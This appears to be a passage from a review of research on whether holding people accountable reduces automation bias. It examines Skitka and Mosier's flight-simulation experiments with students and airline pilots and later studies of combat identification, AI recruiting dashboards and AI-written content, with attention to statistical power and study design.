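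Eight of the experiments counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. Neither count distinguishes right advice from wrong advice. Similarly, if accountability lowered people's ratings of trust, we still wouldn't know whether it had improved their decisions. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's directives were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones.

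Even following right advice can be ambiguous, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that avoid this problem by using an answer recorded before the advice appears. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Suppose a doctor switches in 15 of 20 cases where she was wrong and the AI was right, and keeps her answer in 4 of 10 where she was right and the AI was wrong. Her scores are 0.75 for AI reliance and 0.40 for self-reliance. If accountability raised her self-reliance to 0.70 and left her AI reliance at 0.75, she would have become better at telling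 good advice from bad. If her AI reliance also fell to 0.45, she might only have become less willing to change her answers.

Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for a first answer in this way. That suits a doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, but not a pilot whose aid displays a warning before she has looked at anything. It may also change the effect of accountability, because an accountable doctor who has committed herself to a diagnosis may defend it against good advice, as the model of Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger predicts. Her relative AI reliance would then fall because she had to answer before seeing the advice.

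## Student experiments on accountability and automation errors, 1994–2000

The first experiments on accountability and automation bias used a simulated flight that students could learn in one sitting. Linda Skitka ran them at the University of Illinois at Chicago with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. This section starts with how students behaved when nobody asked them to justify anything, because that baseline determines how much accountability could improve.

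### The simulated flight

According to Skitka's NASA report, the software divided a 14-inch computer screen into four parts. At the top right, students used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a circle that kept drifting away. This tracking task ran the whole time and needed the most attention. At the bottom right, a pink square crossed a map and passed red and blue triangles called waypoints. At each waypoint, students had to press the button of the matching colour, as if radioing their position to a tower.

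The gauges were at the bottom left. When one moved into a red zone, students had to press the button for that gauge, and when three were in the red together, they had to press a reset button. A gauge went back to normal after 10 seconds if nobody responded. The aid's messages appeared at the top left, announcing each event and recommending a response. To check a message, students only had to look at another part of the same screen, although they might lose the drifting circle while looking.

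After two five-minute practice runs with feedback, students completed eight trials that lasted a little over an hour in total. The trials contained 100 events, or about one every 40 seconds. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a false directive on another six. Each set of six contained two waypoint events, two involving a single gauge and two involving three gauges. Students knew that the aid, unlike the map and gauges, could fail.

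### Errors when nobody was accountable

Skitka first gave this task to 80 students, half of them with the aid and half without. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false directives, and only one student followed none.

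Even so, the students with the aid averaged more correct responses over all 100 events, 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it. The table splits these totals by type of event. The figures for the six unannounced events and the six false directives are six minus the average number of errors.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right directive | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
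| Aid fails to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gives a false directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 6.00 in the last column is inferred, because the totals add up only if Skitka credited the unaided students with all six false-directive events, although they had no aid to mislead them. With the aid, students therefore gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six. They would have been better off without it if the new errors were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ordinary ones it prevented.

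The unaided students' near-perfect record on the six unannounced events may be partly due to the scoring, which counted even a wrong button press as noticing the event. They responded correctly to only 82% of the other 88 events.

The published article's abstract omits the finding that the aid improved overall performance. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) omits it too. It reported that students missed 41% of the unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and called for alarm about modern cockpit design. Both percentages are right, but they describe only six events in 100.

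Counting only omission and commission errors would therefore be misleading in this task too. Accountable students who ignored the aid and used only the map and gauges would presumably make almost no errors of either kind, but their total would fall by about five. Students who kept the full benefit of the aid and avoided both kinds of error would score about 95.

### Accountability for accuracy, speed or overall performance

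In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a tracking and monitoring task with an automated aid. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for their accuracy and some for their speed, and did not hold the others accountable. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) summarise the experiment in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration.

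Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. They were also more vigilant, and more checking of the aid was associated with lower error rates. Response times did not differ.

Mosier and colleagues mention no such benefit for students who were accountable for speed. The rule for when a check is worth the trouble would predict this, because checking takes time and these students had to answer for slow responses. The lack of a reported benefit also suggests that people prepare for the particular questions they expect rather than becoming more careful in general, so an organisation that asks its staff mainly about delays may get fast work and no extra checking.

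Neither the paper's abstract nor the 2012 summary gives the number of students, the wording each group heard, the average number of errors in each condition or how the researchers measured checking. Without the averages, readers cannot tell whether accountability prevented most of the errors or only a few. It is also hard to know which elements of accountability the students experienced without the wording they heard.

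The summary also leaves out how accountable students scored on events the aid announced correctly. Those scores would show whether accountability led to more accurate decisions, as Mosier and colleagues conclude, or whether students made fewer of these two kinds of error because they paid less attention to the aid. Two results make the second explanation less likely. Accountable students checked more, which they would have had no reason to do if they had stopped using the aid. They also responded as quickly as the others, and they would probably have been slower if they had needed to find every event themselves.

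Random assignment supports the claim that accountability reduced errors. Whether it did so by making students check more is less certain, since students who check more may also be quicker learners or more interested in the task. Checking is still a plausible explanation, because in this simulation a student who looked at the right instrument would know immediately whether the aid was wrong.

Mosier and colleagues infer from the response times that checking took no significant time. That is easy to believe for a task on a single screen, but much less likely for a doctor who has to open a drug reference or a recruiter who has to read a file. An employer who wants more checking in those jobs will probably have to accept slower work.

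### What happened when students were only told to check

Skitka tested whether simply telling people to verify what the aid displays would get the same result. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directives, and another that they must. A third group was also told that they must, but first learned what omission and commission errors are, that people who use automated aids tend to make them, and how to prevent them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

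On average, students followed 3.25 of the six false directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Only the training made a significant difference, and only to commission errors:

| Training | False directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

The experiment was too small to be sure of Skitka's conclusion that telling students they must verify had no impact. Each training group had only about 32 individuals or pairs, and their scores varied widely, so the difference of 0.53 between the top two rows could be chance or a real effect of useful size. A safer conclusion is that the instruction did not come close to solving the problem, since students who had heard it still followed more than half of the false directives.

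None of these measures reduced omission errors. The "Verify" prompt's failure is unsurprising, because it appeared with the aid's messages and an omission error happens when there is no message. The training's failure is more surprising, because the trained students were told to monitor the instruments even when the aid displayed nothing. Accountability did reduce omission errors in the 2000 experiment. This is probably that experiment's most interesting result, because Tetlock's experiments had not tested whether accountability would keep people watching a gauge. But accountability and training were tested in different experiments, and nobody compared them directly.

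A second person in the cockpit did not help either. Skitka had thought the effect could go either way, since people often try harder when others are present but also leave work to each other. In the pairs, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The presence of another person is one part of accountability, and this experiment suggests that it is not enough. However, the co-pilot had arithmetic to do and no authority over the pilot, and so was a poor substitute for an examiner.

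### Why students missed events and followed false directives

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, in which students stopped watching the instruments because they expected the aid to tell them when something happened. They attributed commission errors to a combination of students not using information that contradicted the aid and believing that its judgment was better than their own. Accountability gives people a reason to check the instruments, but it may do little about misplaced trust in the aid.

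Skitka tried to separate these causes of commission errors by showing people all the information. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges and an airport either near or far.

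Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students as a group favoured neither. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. In the simulated flight, the false directives had called for action while the gauges usually implied that students should do nothing, so a preference for action could have explained the errors. In this scenario both sources recommended a shutdown, so a preference for action could not explain the students' choices.

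Skitka took the result as evidence that people make commission errors because they fail to check, rather than because they see the contrary evidence and discount it, which would be encouraging for accountability. But a student reading a page that gives the reliability of each source has no circle to track and no 10-second limit, and can hardly avoid comparing the two numbers. The average also obscures two clusters of scores, one on the computer's side of zero and one on the gauges' side, so some students did lean towards the computer even with all the information in view. This fits the 2000 explanation better, because that explanation allows for trust in the aid as well as failure to check the instruments.

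The students' trust in the aid is odd. In the 80-student experiment, everyone with the aid remembered afterwards that the other instruments were accurate, and on average they thought the aid less reliable than it was, so they can't have thought it through and concluded that the aid was better than the gauges. Aviation Today gives two possible explanations. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people treat computers as authority figures and conform to them. The magazine itself added that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine. If so, accountability could help indirectly by getting pilots to watch the gauges all along, which would give them less reason to doubt themselves.

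Skitka also asked the 40 students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This is more direct evidence for Cummings's idea of offloading than research on groups of people, because it involves an actual aid. But the students answered after the task, and someone who had followed the aid for an hour might say it had taken over the job even if feeling less responsible had not caused the errors.

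The same problem affects students' estimates of how often the aid had failed. Students who thought it had given more false directives made fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.44 for commission errors. It would be natural to conclude that distrust protected them. But a student who follows a false directive without looking at the gauge never learns that it was false, so careful students would report more failures simply because they had caught more. (Skitka's text gives the relationship the other way round, with fewer errors among students who thought the aid most reliable, but this contradicts the correlations she reports.)

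### The conference reports of 1994 and 1996

Earlier conference reports on the accountability work are easy to misread. The research goes back at least to *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994), a single page in the proceedings of a human factors conference. In 1996 the group presented results from both students and professional pilots.

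Burdick and colleagues reported that automation bias was less common among people who "perceived themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance". *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it and made significantly fewer errors than those who did not.

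Taken literally, these statements compare people by how accountable they felt, not by what the researchers had told them to expect. Feelings of accountability were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the people could explain the results.

For the students, the wording may just loosely describe the assigned groups, because the 2000 paper attributes lower error rates to making participants accountable. It cannot describe the pilots' assigned groups, because Mosier and colleagues found that the accountability they assigned had no significant effect. A reader could not tell from the 1996 abstracts that the two experiments differed in this way.

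The reports should probably not count as separate confirmations either, because all three publications may well draw on the same student experiment. Both 1996 abstracts describe two samples, although only *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* identifies them as students and commercial pilots. Burdick and colleagues refer to accountability for accuracy or performance, the two kinds that reduced errors in the 2000 paper.

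### How far the students' results reach

Students were a reasonable choice for a first test. They had no flying habits to unlearn, the researchers could assign them to conditions at random, and the simulation made it clear which responses were errors. If accountability had made no difference in the simulation, where checking took only a glance and always gave the right answer, there would have been little reason to expect it to help in a real cockpit.

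The same features probably made success easier. In the 80-student experiment, the aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, and students had been told it would not be perfect. Someone at work may use an aid for months without seeing it fail, so accountability that made students look at the gauges might not be enough to make that person look. An hour-long experiment also can't show whether people stay vigilant once they are used to the prospect of being questioned.

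The small number of failures also creates a statistical problem. In the 144-student experiment, the number of false directives followed had a standard deviation of 1.88. With that much variation, an experimenter would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one error per person. A smaller experiment could easily miss a reduction that would be useful to an airline. An accountability experiment with four groups would need about 220 people, which is feasible with students but very difficult with airline pilots.

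Skitka's students also had less at stake than pilots do. They took part for course credit, and nothing happened to them if they missed a gauge. Having to explain an error may be the only unpleasant consequence for a student who makes one, so adding accountability changes the situation a great deal. Pilots are already responsible for passengers, have a licence to protect, and know that investigators will examine any serious mistake. Having to justify their decisions to a researcher adds little to that, which may be one reason it had no significant effect on them.

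## The experiment with airline pilots

In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published an experiment on accountability and automation bias with experienced airline pilots. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This could be because accountability works only when people have internalised it, meaning they hold themselves to account whatever a researcher tells them, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

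### The flights and the false fire warning

The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which screens have replaced most of the dials. They flew a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a crew's equipment and duties. The flights included automation failures in which pilots could make both omission and commission errors.

Aviation Today gives more detail about the group's trials with pilots, which appear to be the same experiment. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine indication and crew alert system, which displays messages about faults, displayed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots during flight preparation that five other indicators could also reveal a fire, so the pilots could check the warning against them.

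Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire after the trial, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdown could be defended because ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing a healthy engine, but the pilots erred by their own standard, so teaching it to them again would probably not have helped.

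### What the two groups heard

The accountable pilots learned that the study would analyse pilots' performance in heavily automated cockpits. According to a 2012 report by Mosier and colleagues, the experimenters told these pilots that they would monitor them, collect data on their performance and evaluate how they used the automated systems. The pilots also expected an interview afterwards in which they would have to justify their performance and their strategies for using the automation.

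The experimenters described the study to the other pilots only as one about the pilot's role in such cockpits, and did not mention an interview. They said that the data-collection computer had broken down, so nobody would record the pilots' performance. To make this convincing, they switched off the monitors at the observation station while the pilots were in the room and turned the video camera away.

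This strong contrast combines being watched, recorded, evaluated and questioned, so even a clear effect would not have shown which of these mattered. The instruction also differed from those that were effective with students, who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, while the pilots had to answer for how they used the automation. A pilot might reasonably think that using the automation well means checking it, but she might also think that researchers who study heavily automated cockpits want her to make full use of it. In that case, the instruction would give her no reason to distrust a warning.

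### What the null result can rule out

The researchers found no significant effect of the assigned condition on performance. How much this tells us depends on the number of pilots. Random assignment never produces perfectly equal groups, so a real effect has to be large enough to stand out from chance differences between them. With n₁ pilots in one group and n₂ in the other, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

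2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%. If 25 pilots are split into groups of 12 and 13, the formula gives 1.12, and a correction for small samples raises this to 1.17. The table gives corrected figures for several sizes, along with the chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

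| Pilots in the two groups | Difference with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 1.17 | 22% |
| 25 and 25 | 0.81 | 41% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.57 | 70% |
| 64 and 64 | 0.50 | 80% |

For comparison, teaching Skitka's students about the two kinds of error reduced their commission errors by 1.25 out of six, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. An experiment with groups of 12 and 13 pilots would detect an effect of that size only about 36% of the time. If the two groups had the same average, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.83 standard deviations in favour of accountability to 0.83 against it. A null result from groups this small is therefore compatible with accountability being quite useful or quite harmful.

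Low statistical power is a much less plausible explanation for the fire warning result. If virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, then virtually all the accountable ones did too. If there were 12 accountable pilots and all of them made this error, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 22% of similar pilots would leave the engine running under the same instruction. Accountability may have had an effect elsewhere in the flight, but it did not come close to eliminating this error.

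Because almost all the pilots responded to the false alarm in the same way, their responses cannot distinguish careful pilots from careless ones. The lower error rate among pilots who felt accountable must therefore have come mainly from omission errors, and it gives little reason to think that feeling accountable protects anyone from a convincing false alarm.

### Did feeling accountable make pilots check?

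Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that pilots with a stronger internalised sense of accountability for how they used the automation checked its functioning more often and made fewer errors. She takes this to suggest that accountability encourages more analytical thinking. Like Mosier and colleagues in 1996, she does not mention there that the condition pilots were assigned to had made no significant difference.

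But nobody had randomly assigned the feeling. A careful pilot may both check her instruments and say that she feels accountable, because both are part of how she sees her job. An invented example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose that 10 of 20 pilots are careful and make one error each, while the other 10 make three each. Eight of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, but only three of the others do. The numbers then look like this:

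| | Careful pilots | Other pilots | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they feel accountable | 8 | 3 | 1.55 |
| Do not say so | 2 | 7 | 2.56 |

In this example, pilots who feel accountable make about one fewer error on average, but the feeling doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Telling the other pilots to feel accountable would change their questionnaire answers but not how many errors they made.

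If the pilots answered after flying, their answers may also reflect how well they thought they had done. Differences in experience could also affect the result. Mosier and colleagues write in their 2012 report that more experienced pilots showed a greater tendency towards automation bias. They also cite a 1994 study by Riley in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems that had failed. If experienced pilots also worried less about having to explain themselves, experience could partly explain the link between felt accountability and errors. Comparing pilots with similar experience would help to rule this out, but a small experiment leaves few pilots to compare.

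Felt accountability may still have an effect. The student experiment, in which the researchers assigned accountability, is independent evidence that it can reduce errors. The internalisation account could also be true even though the assigned groups did not differ, because an instruction may do little to change how people feel. If the feeling prevented one error per pilot, but the instruction produced it in only an extra 20% of pilots, and the standard deviation were one error, a study would need almost 400 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the instruction's effect.

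But the same reasoning makes the internalisation account very hard to refute, because its supporters can say that pilots internalised an instruction whenever they improve after it and failed to internalise it whenever they don't. For the account to be useful to an airline, its supporters would have to identify in advance something that makes pilots internalise accountability, and then show that it reduces their errors.

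### Had the pilots reached a ceiling?

The instruction may have failed because professional pilots, unlike students, already feel as accountable as they can. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the evidence.

Some pilots did not report feeling accountable, which is why the researchers could compare them with pilots who did. Those who did not had room to feel more accountable, so a ceiling effect can at most explain why the instruction had no effect on the pilots who already felt accountable. It would still be surprising if the instruction had no effect on the pilots who most needed it.

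Performance also had plenty of room to improve, since almost every pilot shut down a healthy engine. If professional accountability was already at its maximum, that maximum was not enough to get pilots to follow a rule they believed in. The ceiling account would therefore imply that airlines already had most of the benefit of accountability, and that they should try to prevent such errors through training or cockpit design instead.

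Some evidence suggests that the equipment matters a good deal. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically. The article gives too little detail about that experiment to compare it directly with the accountability one. Still, a difference of 50 percentage points is large enough to show up in a fairly small sample.

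Time pressure may also be part of the problem. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which she and her colleagues gave pilots conflicting information about a fault. The pilots generally took longer over such conflicts, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. But when they had to diagnose the fault quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. Pilots seem to check when they notice a conflict and have time to resolve it. A fire warning makes people want to act at once, and an accountable pilot may be more afraid of having to explain a delay than a mistaken shutdown.

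### Pilots remembered evidence that was not there

When pilots described how they had decided to shut down the engine, many remembered several indicators that confirmed the fire, though the simulator had not displayed them. They used these indicators to justify the shutdown. Mosier calls this phantom memory. It also occurred in a study of air crews that Mosier, Skitka and others published in 2001.

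Mosier attributes phantom memory to a tendency to see what one expects, and thinks experience can make it worse. A pilot who has learned that fire warnings come with other signs may look at the panel and believe the signs are there. Alternatively, the pilots may have made up the memory later without realising it. They believed that a message alone did not justify a shutdown, and they knew they had shut down the engine, so they may have inferred that they must have seen something else.

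Whether pilots misperceive the panel at the time or misremember it later affects how much accountability can help. If they misperceive it, persuading them to look won't always help, because a glance may seem to confirm the warning. They would have to look closely enough to notice what was missing. If the false memory forms afterwards, a glance before the shutdown might still have prevented the mistake. An experimenter could investigate this by stopping the simulation as soon as the pilot shuts down the engine and asking what each indicator shows. Many errors at that point would suggest misperception, while errors that appeared only in a later interview would suggest that the false memory formed afterwards.

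Either way, phantom memory is a problem for anyone who wants to hold pilots accountable by interviewing them. Suppose the chief pilot asks our pilot why she shut down the engine, and she replies that the message and two other indicators pointed to a fire. She believes this, and her answer describes the kind of checking he wants to encourage. Unless he compares it with a recording of the displays, he will praise her for a check she may never have made, and she will learn nothing that would help her with the next false warning.

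Pilots who sincerely remember indicators that never appeared may also remember checks they never made, which is a reason to be careful with their accounts of their own habits. Mosier cites a 2004 study of incident reports in which pilots were more likely to describe checking and cross-checking their indicators when they had equipment problems than when they had traffic problems in good visibility. They may have done so, but they may also have misremembered. Pilots' reports of how accountable they felt during the flight could be unreliable for the same reason.

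### A design that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would give pilots the instructions and then, before they fly, ask how accountable they feel. If the two groups gave similar answers, the instruction had probably not changed how the pilots felt, and we could learn little from their performance about whether accountability reduces errors. If the accountable group felt much more accountable but made as many errors as the other group, that would be evidence that accountability does not reduce errors, provided the experiment was large enough.

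The experiment could be large enough with a realistic number of pilots if each flew twice, once expecting an interview and once not, in random order. Comparing each pilot with herself removes much of the variation between careful and careless pilots. If scores on the two flights have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 pilots would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, whereas two separate groups would need 128 pilots in total. The failures would have to differ between flights, and the experimenter could not reveal the first set until both flights were over, because a pilot who discovered that one fire warning had been false would be suspicious of the next. Even then, she might carry over habits from the flight on which she expected an interview, which is why the order has to vary.

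The flights should also include false warnings that are less persuasive than an engine fire, so that some pilots catch them and some do not. Eye-tracking cameras could record whether a pilot looked at an indicator, so the experimenter would not have to rely on her memory. The cameras could not show whether she understood what she saw, so the experimenter would still need to stop some flights and ask.

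Testing internalisation would require a way to produce it. Before flying, some pilots chosen at random could write down what evidence they would need before shutting down an engine, and agree to explain any departure from that standard. The others would expect only the usual interview. If the pilots who made the written commitment felt more accountable, checked more and made fewer errors than the others, that would support the internalisation account but not prove it, because writing down the standard might simply remind pilots to look at the other indicators. A third group could write down the same standard without having to answer for it, to show how much of the improvement came from the reminder.

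## Later experiments, from target identification to AI advice

Few researchers have repeated the full design of the student experiment of 2000, in which researchers decided at random who had to answer for their decisions, gave everyone an aid that was sometimes wrong, and counted how many of its errors people missed or accepted. In 2019, Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability among people working with automation, including the student experiment.

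Most later researchers changed at least one part of the design. Some reminded people of their responsibility or paid them for correct answers, which is different from telling them they will have to give their reasons. Others measured how much people used an AI system, but not whether they followed it when it was wrong. Many of these experiments used tasks more like present-day office work, but only a few came close to testing the original effect.

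### Identifying targets with an unreliable aid

The other study Wilkins found was *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss (2017). Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, which involves telling friendly forces from enemies, with an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others, and some students were held accountable while others were not. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

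Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may improve identification and offset the harm an unreliable aid does. That may be right, but a gap between two groups can close because the worse group improves or because the better one deteriorates. Take the three imaginary groups used earlier to separate sensitivity from distrust. The control group followed 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, the more discerning group A 95% and 40%, and the merely suspicious group B 70% and 40%. If these shares stayed the same whatever the aid's reliability, the groups would be correct this often:

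| Group | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| A | 88% | 81% | 7 points |
| B | 68% | 66% | 2 points |

The gap almost vanishes in group B, although its members do much worse than the control group with the better aid and hardly any better with the poorer one. Group A improves a great deal with both aids but still shows a clear gap. The example is too simple, because real students would probably trust a worse aid less, but it shows that a vanishing gap is not good evidence of better judgment. Good evidence would be accountable students making fewer errors than other students with the 60% aid, and no more errors than them with the 80% aid.

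The experiment was also small. If the researchers split the 52 students evenly, there were 13 in each combination of reliability and accountability. With groups that small, a real difference of 0.8 standard deviations between the two aids would not be statistically significant about half the time, so the experiment could have missed a gap among accountable students. Accountability would have had to change the gap between the aids by about 1.6 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

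Both aids were much less reliable than most that people use at work. Under the rule for when a check is worth the effort, fairly mild accountability could be enough to make people check aids like these, but not enough to make them check an aid that is right 94% of the time. The experiment is the closest to a replication with a different task. It gives the 1990s result some support, but it is weak evidence about aids that seldom fail.

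### Sharing staff with an automated partner

Wilkins's own experiment gave players an automated partner but no advice to accept or reject. For 16 minutes, each player ran one hospital while a computer agent ran another, and the two could lend each other staff. The agent was programmed to lend staff about as readily as the player did. The workload changed every four minutes, so that one hospital was busy while the other was quiet. A player who lent staff in a quiet spell could hope to get some back in a busy one.

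The accountable players, who lent more staff, treated an average of 79.6 patients, 3.0 fewer than the other players. Their agents treated an average of 57.95, 4.75 more than the other players' agents. Together the two hospitals treated 1.75 more patients, a difference that chance could easily explain. The accountable players did not report a significantly heavier workload on any of six scales, and they rated their own effort slightly lower than the other players did.

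*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) very probably reports the same experiment as Wilkins's thesis, which Erin Chiou supervised. Both describe 40 participants, half of whom expected to justify their strategy, and the results agree on every measure they share, so we should count them as one study. The article adds that accountable players took longer to make decisions. Wilkins had not analysed speed in his thesis, but he had suggested that slower reactions might be one reason accountable players treated fewer patients. In the 2000 experiment, by contrast, accountability did not slow students down.

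The experiment suggests that expecting an interview can change how people work with a machine, but it doesn't test whether they catch the machine's mistakes. The agent gave no false information, and the researchers set no correct number of nurses to lend, so lending a nurse was not an automation error. Accountability also led players to give the agent more resources, which would have been a harmful form of reliance if the agent had been bad at its job.

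### Choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard

*Check the box!* comes closer to the original question because its aid made errors that participants could find. Ninety-three people, nine in ten of them full-time students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard. The dashboard overrated two of the ten, who each lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because the software had not recognised the academic title "Magister".

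The first level of the dashboard showed all the applicants and their ratings. The second gave each applicant's background, with further pages of detail, and was the only level where participants could find the errors. The third contained transcripts of a chatbot asking applicants about their personalities.

A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also learned how the AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to verify the ratings before deciding. A third group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and that participants were obliged to verify the ratings and were responsible for the selection. Its members also learned that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

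The third instruction therefore did more than remind participants of their duty, but it was weaker than the interviews of the 1990s. It did not mention anyone who would ask the questions or judge the answers. Most experiments end with a questionnaire, so some participants may have thought the instruction referred only to that.

These were the averages:

| | Control | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
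|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detail pages visited, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Transcript pages visited, first job | 1.43 | 2.76 | 1.66 |
| Transcript pages visited, second job | 1.21 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
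| Participants' own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more, though not on every measure. The warned group visited significantly more detail pages than the control group for the first job and significantly more transcript pages for the second. Responsibility had no significant effect on any measure of checking. Neither instruction significantly improved the choice of applicants.

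One reason the warned group checked more without choosing better may be that it looked in the wrong place. For the second job, its significant increase in checking was in the personality transcripts, which could not reveal the dashboard's errors. There was also little room for improvement, because the control group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. Most participants were evidently not copying the dashboard's ranking. If its top five included both overrated applicants, anyone who copied it would have chosen at most three suitable applicants.

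The warned group nevertheless rated its own decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs. Two of the four statements used for this rating were about whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. People who had clicked through more pages would score higher on those two, even if they chose the same applicants. An employer who judged such a warning by recruiters' confidence afterwards would overestimate how well it had worked.

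Across all participants, those who explored the second level more chose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. But the warning increased some checking without measurably improving decisions, so part of the correlation is probably because careful people both read more and choose better. The correlation therefore doesn't show that getting people to check more will improve their decisions. The same problem arose with the pilots who said they felt accountable.

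### How much does the null result on responsibility tell us?

The null result on responsibility does not rule out a useful effect. For the first job, the responsible group visited 2.15 more detail pages than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more. That range includes the warning's estimated effect of 6.86 pages. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations, but a comparison of 28 people with 32 would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time. In choosing applicants, the responsible group did slightly better than the control group for one job and slightly worse for the other.

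It is also unclear whether the instruction made people feel more responsible. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible for the decision under data protection law. The responsible group averaged 3.50 and the control group 2.64. But this statement combines whether people checked, whether they felt responsible, and whether the law was the reason. Participants in the control group had not read about the law, so they could feel entirely responsible and still disagree with the statement.

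The researchers suggest that all participants may have expected the experimenters to evaluate them, which would have made the control group feel more responsible too. They also suggest that people improve when they are responsible for the process but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This explanation fits less well, since the instruction had said that participants would be asked about their reasoning.

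*Check the box!* can fairly be read as a partial replication that failed to find the 1990s effect, with a weaker instruction and a sample too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It raises the possibility that knowing that an aid makes errors has more effect than knowing that you are responsible. Skitka's students knew in every condition that the aid made errors, so accountability may have worked there by giving them a reason to act on that knowledge. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes a separate test in which one group learned what percentage of an AI system's recommendations were wrong, another learned what percentage were right, and a control group learned neither. An experiment that independently varied this kind of information and whether participants expected an interview could test whether people need both.

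### Verifying AI-written material for a manager

The largest recent test is *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), a set of six experiments with a total of 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees from various industries. Participants received AI-generated material that could contain plausible but false statements, rather than a recommendation to accept or reject.

In the first experiment, participants imagined working for a marketing agency whose client, a clothing shop, wanted four social media posts. The posts had to mention the shop's opening hours, its click-and-collect service and free shipping on orders over $50. Participants in the high-accountability condition learned that they had to verify all the AI's content thoroughly, submit it to their manager for review and justify their decisions. The others had low accountability for checking the content. The later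 experiments used other kinds of office work:

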